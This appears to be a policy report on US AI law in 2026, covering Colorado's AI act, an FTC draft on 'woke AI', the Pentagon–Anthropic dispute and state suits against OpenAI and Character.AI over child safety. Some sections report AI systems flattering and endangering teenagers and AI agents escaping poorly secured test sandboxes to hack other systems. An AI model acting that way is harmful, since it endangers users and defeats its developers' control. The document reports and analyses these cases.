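In May the legislature repealed the act and passed a replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027. The House vote was 57 to 6, so more than a dozen Republicans must have supported it. The new law relies more on disclosure and consumer rights than the old one. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the new law measures bias by existing civil rights laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

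The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they had already been under pressure for two years to rewrite the act, so it's impossible to tell from the timing how much the federal campaign achieved. The state replaced the original act before it took effect, so nobody was penalised under it.

### How the FTC turns bias into deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft for public comment, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Commissioners had approved it by two votes to none (FTC, 2026). Both commissioners were Republicans, and Trump's dismissals had left no Democrat to dissent. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI.

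The FTC starts from its usual three-part test for deception. First, a company must have made a claim, left something out or done something that is likely to mislead. Second, the claim, omission or act must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. Third, it must be material, meaning that it could affect what the consumer buys or does.

In the commissioners' view, AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. PPC Land reports that the FTC quotes advertising that calls Anthropic's Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure that more than 90 per cent of users don't check an AI system's answers.

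The FTC then reasons that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers a system towards a goal they didn't choose and wouldn't expect. Its example is a developer who, without telling users, trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. The company's motive makes no difference. Ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, don't count as deception in themselves because the company didn't choose them.

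A company can avoid liability by telling users about the steering, but the notice has to be prominent enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service doesn't qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) questions whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

The FTC says that if Colorado's law leads a developer to alter its system's outputs and hide the change, the developer can't use that law as a defense. The commissioners add that federal law displaces any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. They admit that Congress never said so expressly, so they must rely on implied preemption, where a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one. They think Colorado's replacement law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original.

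The FTC makes two exceptions that matter for safety. It accepts that reasonable consumers don't expect an AI system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, so a company can block such content without deceiving anyone. ZwillGen reports that the FTC also exempts cybersecurity measures.

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment deadline. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets existing law. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to prove deception in a particular case.

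### Objections from left and right

Part of the FTC's theory is ordinary consumer protection. A company that advertises a neutral assistant but secretly trains it to favour one party, whether left or right, has misled its customers. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for medical, legal and financial help.

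It is hard to decide what counts as steering a model. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that a language model fresh from its first round of training imitates patterns in text and isn't a neutral source of facts that developers later distort. It is of little practical use until developers train it further, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT also chose Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford, and no regulator could say which list was accurate.

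The FTC also makes an assumption about what consumers expect. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that when a claim is only implied, FTC policy may require outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way. According to Public Knowledge and its co-authors, the commissioners cite no survey, study or complaint data. The companies' warnings to users make the assumption harder to defend. ICLE, a research centre that favours uniform national rules for AI, lists terms of service in which five developers warn users that outputs may be wrong. But these warnings cover mistakes, so a user who has read one still wouldn't know about deliberate political steering.

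Free speech is the most widely shared objection, and Republican FTC chairmen once took a similar view. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall that in 2004 Chairman Timothy Muris declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the FTC would have had to judge the news itself. In 2020 another Republican chairman, Joe Simons, said the agency's authority covered commercial speech but not "political content curation". Szóka and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answers deserve similar protection, and they cite a 2024 Supreme Court decision that government may not "un-bias" private expression it considers biased. The ACLU agrees about chatbots' answers but not about hiring and lending software. It argues that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, so a state can forbid discrimination there without restricting speech.

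Public Knowledge and its co-authors warn that a later FTC could use the same power against models whose answers on climate science or vaccines it disliked. They would rather companies publish facts, such as a model's training sources or system prompt, than have to admit to an ideology. Conservatives have reason to worry about future commissioners too. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, object that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if that one still burdens innovation and expression.

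The preemption argument is the weakest part of the proposal. A court can find an implied conflict if a company can't obey both state and federal law, but a developer could obey both by following Colorado's law and telling users so. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that complying with a law that protects consumers doesn't deceive them. ICLE knows of no relevant state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the FTC Act.

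The FTC could instead argue that the state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes. In Arnold & Porter's version of this argument, fear of liability in Colorado could push developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. Courts have narrowed this doctrine, and Moriarty notes that Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty thinks the commissioners deliberately kept their claim weak, since they say that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal law but never say that Colorado's law conflicts.

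Moriarty, who advised Lina Khan at the FTC, also suspects a double standard. Ferguson dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department. That complaint isn't public, but around the same time three states accused Snap of calling the chatbot safe for children when it gave a 13-year-old sexual advice. Moriarty concedes that Ferguson may have objected to something specific in the FTC's complaint. Ferguson has also not ignored child safety, since the FTC under him ordered seven chatbot companies to report on it in September 2025.

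### A chatbot's opinion of Trump and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Missouri tried a version of the FTC's theory a year earlier. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded records of how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers and suggested they might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law.

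Bailey's letters are a clear case of enforcement tied to a partisan agenda. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, which a court could not check against facts, and it is hard to imagine Bailey sending the letters if the chatbots had ranked a Democrat last. The best defence of the inquiry is that only internal records could show whether a company had instructed its model to rank Trump low, but one unflattering answer is weak evidence of such an instruction. Even if letters like these never lead to a court case, a company may change its chatbot's answers to avoid an investigation.

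The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned a government contract, so it wasn't enforcement in the usual sense. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to have the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Trump called Anthropic "woke" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

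Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate statute. As a result, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was excluded from Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

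The government can reasonably refuse to buy a product that comes with limits it dislikes. Punishing the seller is harder to justify, and so is calling Anthropic's two limits "woke", since neither had anything to do with race, sex or party. The July 2025 order objected to DEI in chatbots' answers, but by February 2026 Trump was applying the same label to Anthropic's restrictions on weapons and surveillance.

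### Where party loyalty gave way

Republicans have not reliably supported Trump's campaign against state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium, including its main sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they had lost. But they lost because enough Republicans objected, even after the moratorium's backers tried to win votes by exempting laws on children's online safety. A later attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed.

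In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. The Republicans who signed had little to gain from defending Colorado's rules on discrimination, but a ban would have taken away some of their power to enforce their own states' laws.

By contrast, the Massachusetts Attorney General commented on the FTC's proposal on behalf of 21 attorneys general, all of them Democrats. Like the bipartisan group, they objected to preemption, but they also defended laws against algorithmic discrimination. Republicans may have stayed away for that reason, or because they didn't want to criticise a Republican FTC in public. Arizona's Kris Mayes signed the comment in July and then sued OpenAI in October alongside seven Republicans. She could work with the other party over harm to children and rogue agents, but not over bias. This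 fits the party split over racial discrimination that Jacobson and colleagues found among state legislators.

### What it has meant for laws on catastrophic risk

So far, the focus on "woke AI" has probably protected the laws on catastrophic risk more than it has hurt them. The FTC's preemption theory applies to laws that make companies change what their models tell users. A company can publish the safety plans required by SB 53, California's frontier law, without changing its models' answers. The Justice Department's intervention in April also targeted a discrimination law. New York's governor signed that state's frontier law within days of Trump's December order, so the order did not deter every state.

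Frontier AI laws are more exposed to the parts of the order unrelated to bias. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and frontier laws mostly require disclosure. A national standard from the FCC could also override them. Trump justified these measures mainly by citing the burden of 50 sets of rules and the race with foreign competitors, so California's law would be just as exposed if he dropped every complaint about DEI.

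The FTC's proposal creates some uncertainty about safety training. Developers train their models to refuse to help people build weapons of mass destruction, and the 21 attorneys general cite this as deliberate steering that protects the public. Such refusals don't clearly fall under the FTC's exceptions. The First Amendment may protect some of the technical information that a cautious developer would withhold, such as published research on dangerous viruses, and refusing to explain it isn't a cybersecurity measure. An FTC case seems unlikely, since developers announce these refusals openly and few customers would feel cheated. But PPC Land notes that the FTC never defines where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins, and the Pentagon dispute shows that the administration can call a company "woke" over limits on weapons.

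But the administration doesn't treat every safety restriction as ideological. The Massachusetts Attorney General notes that federal officials delayed the release of certain AI models because the models could find security flaws.

The framing has also done political damage. Child safety laws got a written exemption because campaigners and voters in both parties pressed for one, while the only concession on catastrophic risk was the removal of an insult from a draft. Supporters of frontier laws must now defend them against a White House that describes state regulation as a vehicle for left-wing bias, even though those laws barely touch the subject.

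The FTC's broad reading of implied promises may also be useful to future officials. Moriarty points out that it would apply equally to other things users reasonably expect, such as the security of their data. A later FTC could argue that a company selling AI agents implies that it can control them, and that hiding repeated failures in testing deceives customers. Such a case would resemble the states' suits against OpenAI and wouldn't need a new law.

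## Why do so many state cases concern children?

State attorneys general raised the subject of AI and children well before they sued anyone over it. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, 54 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to set up a commission on AI-enabled child exploitation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). By late November 2026, at least eleven states had sued an AI company in cases that put children at or near the centre.

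### From letters to lawsuits

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies in response to internal documents from Meta. According to the Iowa Attorney General, the documents showed that Meta had let its chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children as young as eight. The attorneys general also alleged that chatbots made eating disorders seem normal and encouraged violence and drug use.

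In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent another letter about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed false beliefs. They demanded safeguards and warned of civil and criminal liability. They were concerned about vulnerable people of any age, but the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) presents the letter mainly as a child-safety measure.

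Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought the first state suit against a chatbot company in January 2026. He sued Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets users talk to invented characters and had more than 20 million monthly users. Coleman alleges that the company designed its characters to imitate friendship and empathy, and that it told parents the service was suitable for minors even though minors could easily get around its age limits and filters. The complaint refers to the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old. In one case it describes, a girl mentioned her intention to kill herself about 50 times and nobody alerted her parents. Coleman wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the profits the company made from the alleged conduct.

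Florida's James Uthmeier, also a Republican, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. In late September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main demands, which are that OpenAI build no new models without independent guardrails and that it keep minors off ChatGPT.

On 14 October, the same day as the eight coordinated suits against OpenAI, a bipartisan coalition of 40 attorneys general intervened in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. It had restricted minors' access to some features, but only voluntarily, so a buyer could lift the restrictions.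 The states reserved the right to challenge any sale. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had moved to block a sale of users' chats. When Character.AI announced the winning bid for its platform in early December, it said the buyer would not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

Oregon's Democratic attorney general, Dan Rayfield, followed on 17 November with a $2.035 billion suit against OpenAI for "endangering kids and lying to parents", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). He announced the suit as he launched the "Keeping Kids Safe" initiative. He also wants stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

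### How a consumer protection claim works

Florida's complaint illustrates the method. It opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which carries the line "Built with safety in mind", as News From The States reports. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", rejecting OpenAI's claim.

Florida first collects OpenAI's public claims about its products. It cites posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements in which families rely on it to run a farm and a tamale business. It also quotes Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

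The state then looks for evidence that the promises were false. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* highlights two cases from the complaint: Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who allegedly also used ChatGPT. On reliability, Florida cites a study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, got about 45 per cent of questions about world events wrong in some way.

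A state suing for deception has to show that a company's statement was misleading and likely to matter to customers. In most states it doesn't have to prove that a particular parent relied on the statement, or that the chatbot caused a particular death. A family suing over a suicide does have to prove causation, which is hard when a teenager had other troubles. Florida has added claims such as negligence, for which it will also have to prove causation.

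A court can then fine the company for each violation. The maximum in Florida is $10,000, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Arkansas is asking for the same amount, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. At $10,000 each, 20 misleading advertisements would lead to a fine of $200,000, but counting the 200,000 people who saw them would raise it to $2 billion, close to the sum Oregon is seeking. That uncertainty gives a company a strong reason to settle before the court decides.

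States can also sue over what a company left out, or over conduct that is unfair even if nobody lied. Arizona uses all of these routes, as Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains. It accuses OpenAI of:

- making false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings;
- hiding its use of flattery and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent;
- unfairly selling a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age verification;
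- unfairly offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- deceiving customers about hacking by AI systems that escaped from poorly secured tests.

Florida's decision to name Altman follows from state law, which allows personal liability for executives who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them, according to theinnovationattorney in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The complaint quotes an unnamed board member who described Altman as having "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. The quotation is newsworthy, but perhaps the complaint also includes it because it could help show that Altman acted knowingly.

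### Why the method suits cases about children

Companies make unusually specific promises to parents. Lawyers can check an age rating, whereas a court may dismiss a boast about "Ph.D. level experts" as exaggeration that nobody takes literally. Before any state sued OpenAI, Nebraska Attorney General Mike Hilgers accused TikTok of falsely claiming a "12+" rating for an app that should have been "17+", according to State AG Report's *Nebraska AG Sues TikTok for Fueling Youth Mental Health Crisis*. The October plaintiffs now challenge OpenAI's 12+ and 13+ ratings.

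States also have more laws they can use to protect minors. Arkansas sued partly under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, alleging that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. Montana relies on a privacy law that bars companies from using design features to significantly extend a minor's time online without consent. Few states have comparable laws on how a developer must secure an AI test. In February 2025, half a year before the first letter to the chatbot companies, the National Association of Attorneys General identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as its members' main tools against AI products.

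The states also had a recent success to copy. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims about children's safety on its social media platforms. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) puts it at $16.7 billion and lists Kentucky as one of three states behind the suit that led to it. Kentucky was therefore already suing Meta when it became the first state to sue a chatbot company. The private law firm representing Kentucky against Character.AI had also played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media.

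Hilgers's cases show that the same approach can easily be used against different companies. Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Landmark Lawsuit Against TikTok in Nebraska State Court* accuses TikTok of calling an addictive platform "family-friendly". In 2026 Hilgers made much the same claim against the games platform Roblox, as State AG Report's *Nebraska AG Levels Suit Against Roblox over Alleged Child Safety Failures* describes, and then against OpenAI. Roblox and OpenAI are American companies, which suggests that his main argument is not geopolitical, although the TikTok suit also complained that the Chinese government might gain access to users' data.

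None of this forced attorneys general to lead with children. The same statutes cover bad tax advice to adults, which the October plaintiffs also mention. Attorneys general lead with children at least partly because cases about them persuade people. Kristen Mathews, a partner at the law firm Cooley, says in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) that youth protection is "resonating most with people". That appeal would help with both a jury and voters, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the motive was legal or political.

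### Rogue agents in a child-safety suit

Much of the October plaintiffs' complaints concerns how OpenAI develops its models. As Bernard and Hendrix recount, the states call the company's safety image a façade, pointing to its largely abandoned non-profit status and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Citing whistleblowers, they also say OpenAI has rushed from one model release to the next without enough testing.

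Arizona's count on hacking shows how loss of control can become a consumer complaint. The state argues that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test a model, and hid the resulting incidents from customers. OpenAI could reply that people who use ChatGPT for recipes don't choose it for how securely the company tests its models. The states could answer that a company that calls safety "core to our mission" has encouraged customers to care. That is plausible, but a jury will see the link to customers much more easily in a false age rating.

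Iowa has avoided some of this difficulty by bringing a separate legal claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A judge could reject everything Iowa alleges about teenagers and still have to decide whether the tests were lawful. Bird had been pursuing the issue since August, soon after the Hugging Face hack.

The timing suggests that the hack widened these cases. Florida sued in June, before the hack, and focused on what ChatGPT did to its users. Uthmeier asked for a halt to new models only in September, and the eight states that sued in October all brought up rogue agents. Zweifel-Keegan thinks attorneys general took the opportunity to "package a variety of qualms" into each suit. That is probably right, but it also means that child-safety cases let them raise loss of control as soon as they had an incident to cite.

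### Why so many of the plaintiffs are Republicans

Coleman, Uthmeier and seven of the eight October plaintiffs are Republicans. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* notes the "partisan cast" of the October group and contrasts it with the 2023 litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined.

Forty attorneys general, including California's and New York's, signed the filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy on the day the eight sued OpenAI, which makes it hard to conclude that Democrats care less about the issue. Four of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia) signed it too. Signing a notice about a bankrupt company takes little work and provokes little resistance, while a suit against OpenAI could occupy an office for years. Democratic offices were also busy suing the Trump administration. Rayfield's suit in November, a day after California sued over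 the Hugging Face hack, suggests that some of them were just slower.

The Republican plaintiffs weren't following their party's national leaders either. Trump had spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. At the October press conference, Opsahl reports, Kansas's Kris Kobach complained that many members of the Republican-controlled Congress seemed unwilling to restrain AI companies. More than 150 bills were waiting in Congress, and most had not received a committee vote. The title of the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* indicates that Mayes, the one Democrat in the group, made the same central accusation as the Republicans.

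### Who gets to sue under the new chatbot laws

The parties do disagree about who should enforce new laws on chatbots. *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines* (Miller, 2026) found that Republican-led states were leaving enforcement to their attorneys general, while Democrats were turning to lawsuits by consumers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking about 70 chatbot bills in early 2026.

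The Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wrote a model state bill that would classify chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let a state attorney general write safety rules. More than 70 organisations endorsed it, and legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions.

Supporters of letting only the attorney general sue can argue that one public official will weigh the downsides of a case, while private lawyers may sue over trivial breaches to collect fees. A company would also face one plaintiff per state instead of thousands. Supporters of private suits can reply that a grieving family shouldn't have to wait for a politician to take an interest. Families were suing chatbot companies before any state did.

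If only the attorney general can sue, enforcement depends on that official's interest in the law. An attorney general who wants to be known for protecting children will enforce a chatbot law energetically, and a successor with other priorities can stop enforcing it, even if the legislature never repeals it. So the Republican approach leaves more room for a political agenda to influence enforcement. Private suits reduce the dependence on one official, though lawyers who work for a share of the damages have their own reasons to prefer some victims to others.

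The party difference has exceptions. Colorado's Democratic legislature gave the attorney general sole power to enforce its replacement AI law, and Republican attorneys general have hired private firms to bring their chatbot cases.

### Is child protection a pretext?

Critics worry that child-safety enforcement can be used to bring in policies, such as age checks, that would struggle to win support on their own. To keep minors off a service, a company has to check every user's age by asking for identification, scanning their face or estimating their age from their behaviour. The October plaintiffs accuse OpenAI both of gathering too much data about minors and of failing to find out who is a minor. Checking ages could mean gathering even more data about minors, unless the company deletes what it collects for the check. Uthmeier's demand to keep minors off ChatGPT goes further, because it would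 also cut off teenagers who use it harmlessly for homework.

These cases also raise a free speech objection. If a judge orders OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable or less humanlike, the state is deciding how a product may talk to adults as well as children. TechFreedom objected to the FTC's proposal on "woke AI" by arguing that a chatbot's answers deserve protection similar to a news channel's, and that argument applies here too. It is strongest against vague complaints, such as Florida's that users "have lost critical thinking skills", and weak against complaints about a false age rating, since government may punish companies for misleading customers about what they sell.

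The attorneys general have sought publicity. Kobach told reporters that attorneys general don't usually gather to announce a lawsuit and that they had driven three and a half hours to do so. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* advertises the case as the first of its kind. At the Iowa press conference, Bird quoted Altman as recently saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replied that attorneys general "refuse to accept that". But Rayfield launched Oregon's child-safety initiative two weeks after the midterms, too late to help a campaign.

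The counterargument is that officials acted after real harms had occurred. The August 2025 letter followed Meta's documents. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a family's wrongful death suit in 2024. The 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January 2026 after people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Florida opened a criminal investigation in May after prosecutors read chat logs. If a political campaign had been driving enforcement, letters and lawsuits would probably have appeared without new incidents, and mostly they haven't.

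A chat log shows what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, but not what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. The states describe terrible individual cases and give little idea of how common they are. Courts may never resolve these questions because companies tend to settle first, as Google and Character.AI did with suits by families in January 2026.

On balance, the argument that child safety is a pretext is a weak explanation of why attorneys general sue, but a stronger warning about what they may ask for. An official can sincerely care about a child's death and still demand an age check that reduces adults' privacy.

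Companies can use child protection too. OpenAI joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in backing a California ballot measure with protections for users under 18. Critics saw this as a way to avoid stricter state rules. OpenAI has also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls. Features like these are fairly cheap to deliver, so OpenAI has good reason to prefer debating them to debating whether it should be testing its most advanced models at all.

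### Would the remedies make a catastrophe less likely?

Age limits, parental controls and data rules would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Someone trying to build a biological weapon is likely to be an adult and would pass an age check. Parental controls only work once a product is in use at home, so they can't stop an AI system from escaping during a test inside a company. Deleting children's data doesn't make the next model easier to contain.

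Some of the other child-safety demands overlap a little with efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. The states allege that ChatGPT has helped users plan mass shootings, and a company that gets better at spotting such conversations may also get better at spotting people who are planning larger attacks. Reducing sycophancy might also help, if a model that no longer tells users what they want to hear is also more candid with its testers. Nobody has shown that these side benefits are large.

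Some plaintiffs also want remedies aimed directly at loss of control. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas's Tim Griffin, a Republican, has asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Griffin also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. He made these demands in a suit about chatbots and teenagers, and they go well beyond the disclosure that California's frontier law requires.

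Griffin and Uthmeier may have trouble getting what they want, because judges usually fit an order to the violation. If OpenAI's offence was to make false claims about safety, a judge could order it to stop making them, and the company could go on testing as before. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's view that OpenAI is unable to regulate its own technology properly, but that concerns competence more than deception. Arkansas has better grounds in its claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, which don't depend on what OpenAI promised.

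Deception law also exposes a company that talks constantly about safety to more legal risk than a rival that promises nothing, even if the rival takes greater risks. Developers could respond by testing more carefully or by making fewer claims about safety.

Under Arkansas's test for self-improving models, a ban would last until OpenAI demonstrates that an advanced model will act in line with human values. Researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate this, so the ban might never end. Some people would welcome that, but a county judge in Arkansas may hesitate to impose such a ban on a company that develops its models in another state. OpenAI would probably argue that one state can't regulate research across the whole country.

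A settlement seems more likely than such an order, and the attorneys general would probably drop the testing demands first. Both sides know how to write terms for parental controls, data deletion and money, because Meta has just agreed to similar ones. Rules for outside monitors of frontier model tests would require engineers, whom most of these offices don't employ. If OpenAI offers the familiar terms and a large payment, an attorney general who refuses will have to tell parents that safeguards for their children must wait until the two sides agree on how to supervise the company.

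## Does competition with China weaken or redirect enforcement?

When Arkansas and Florida ask a court to halt OpenAI's work on new models, an obvious objection is that Chinese developers would continue theirs. Officials often argue that burdening American companies gives China the lead in AI. Enforcers who accept this argument may bring fewer cases or seek weaker remedies. Competition with China can also redirect enforcement toward Chinese products, while American products with similar faults escape scrutiny.

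### The argument for restraint

The argument for relaxing AI safety rules to compete with China depends on five claims and fails if any of them is false. It assumes that leading in AI brings large military and economic advantages, that the American lead is small, and that safety rules would slow American developers enough to lose it. It also assumes that China wouldn't accept similar limits, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger from lightly supervised American development.

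Few people dispute that leading in AI has advantages. For example, the first country to have models that can find and exploit software flaws can repair its own systems before a rival attacks them.

Estimates of America's AI lead over China vary a lot. In April 2025 a House committee put it at about three months instead of the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A year later CAISI (2026), the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the benchmark tasks it solves, then checks when American models reached the same level. The Chinese company DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model only about two months behind, but CAISI included private tests that the company couldn't have prepared for.

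A mandatory safety review that delayed every new model by two weeks would use up about 15 per cent of a three-month lead over China, or 6 per cent of an eight-month one. The loss wouldn't grow with each release, because developers could work on the next model during the review. A ban on testing or training, however, would set developers back further the longer it lasted. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against Arkansas's proposed ban on self-improving models than against California's frontier law, which mostly requires disclosure.

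Frontier AI laws also bind few companies. California puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts nearly all start-ups from them. A company that spends billions on computing can afford to write a safety plan. Opponents can answer that the main cost comes from lawsuits in many states at once.

China also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to submit public chatbots for security assessment and registration, largely to control political content. Those rules do little to reduce catastrophic risk, but they didn't stop Chinese developers from coming within months of the leading American models.

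It is harder to judge whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American accident. If a reckless Chinese developer would build an uncontrollable system anyway, American caution wouldn't prevent the catastrophe and might leave the United States with weaker tools to respond. But unsafe systems are also a security weakness. A company that can't keep its models inside a test environment may also struggle to keep foreign spies out, and the theft of a model could end the American lead faster than any regulator would. A foreign government could also hijack a badly secured AI agent working inside an American bank or government agency.

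The argument that the US must beat China in AI has had little visible effect on state attorneys general. West Virginia's McCuskey promised to beat China while suing the best-known American AI company. The argument's influence is easier to see in Washington. Trump cited foreign competition in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, and his administration has kept its own safety testing voluntary even after serious incidents. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials settled the details of tests for hacking ability on 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House still hadn't released the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Trump met the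 heads of the largest AI companies and announced a safety pact, which is also voluntary, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Rivalry with China may not be the main cause of this leniency. Trump's advisers dislike regulation in general, and AI companies spend heavily on politics. Both would probably favour voluntary tests even if China had no AI industry.

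### DeepSeek and the House committee

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model close in ability to the best American ones and free to download. Within a month, the Republican governors of Texas and Virginia and the Democratic governor of New York had barred its app from state government devices. Australia and Taiwan adopted similar rules for government systems, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app for the public.

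Like Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", most of these bans were decisions by governments about their own equipment. They also had a privacy justification that wouldn't apply equally to an American chatbot, because DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, where the authorities can demand it. A business that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers avoids that danger, so the privacy case against the model is much weaker.

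The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) made broader accusations against DeepSeek in a report on 16 April 2025. In the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), its Republican chairman and senior Democrat presented the company as a serious threat to national security. According to HSToday's summary, the committee accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington had designated a Chinese military company. The committee also thought DeepSeek had very probably trained its model unlawfully on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. The Taipei Times (2025) reports the committee's claim that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85 per cent of responses to suit the CCP. That figure is plausible only for sensitive subjects such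 as Taiwan or human rights.

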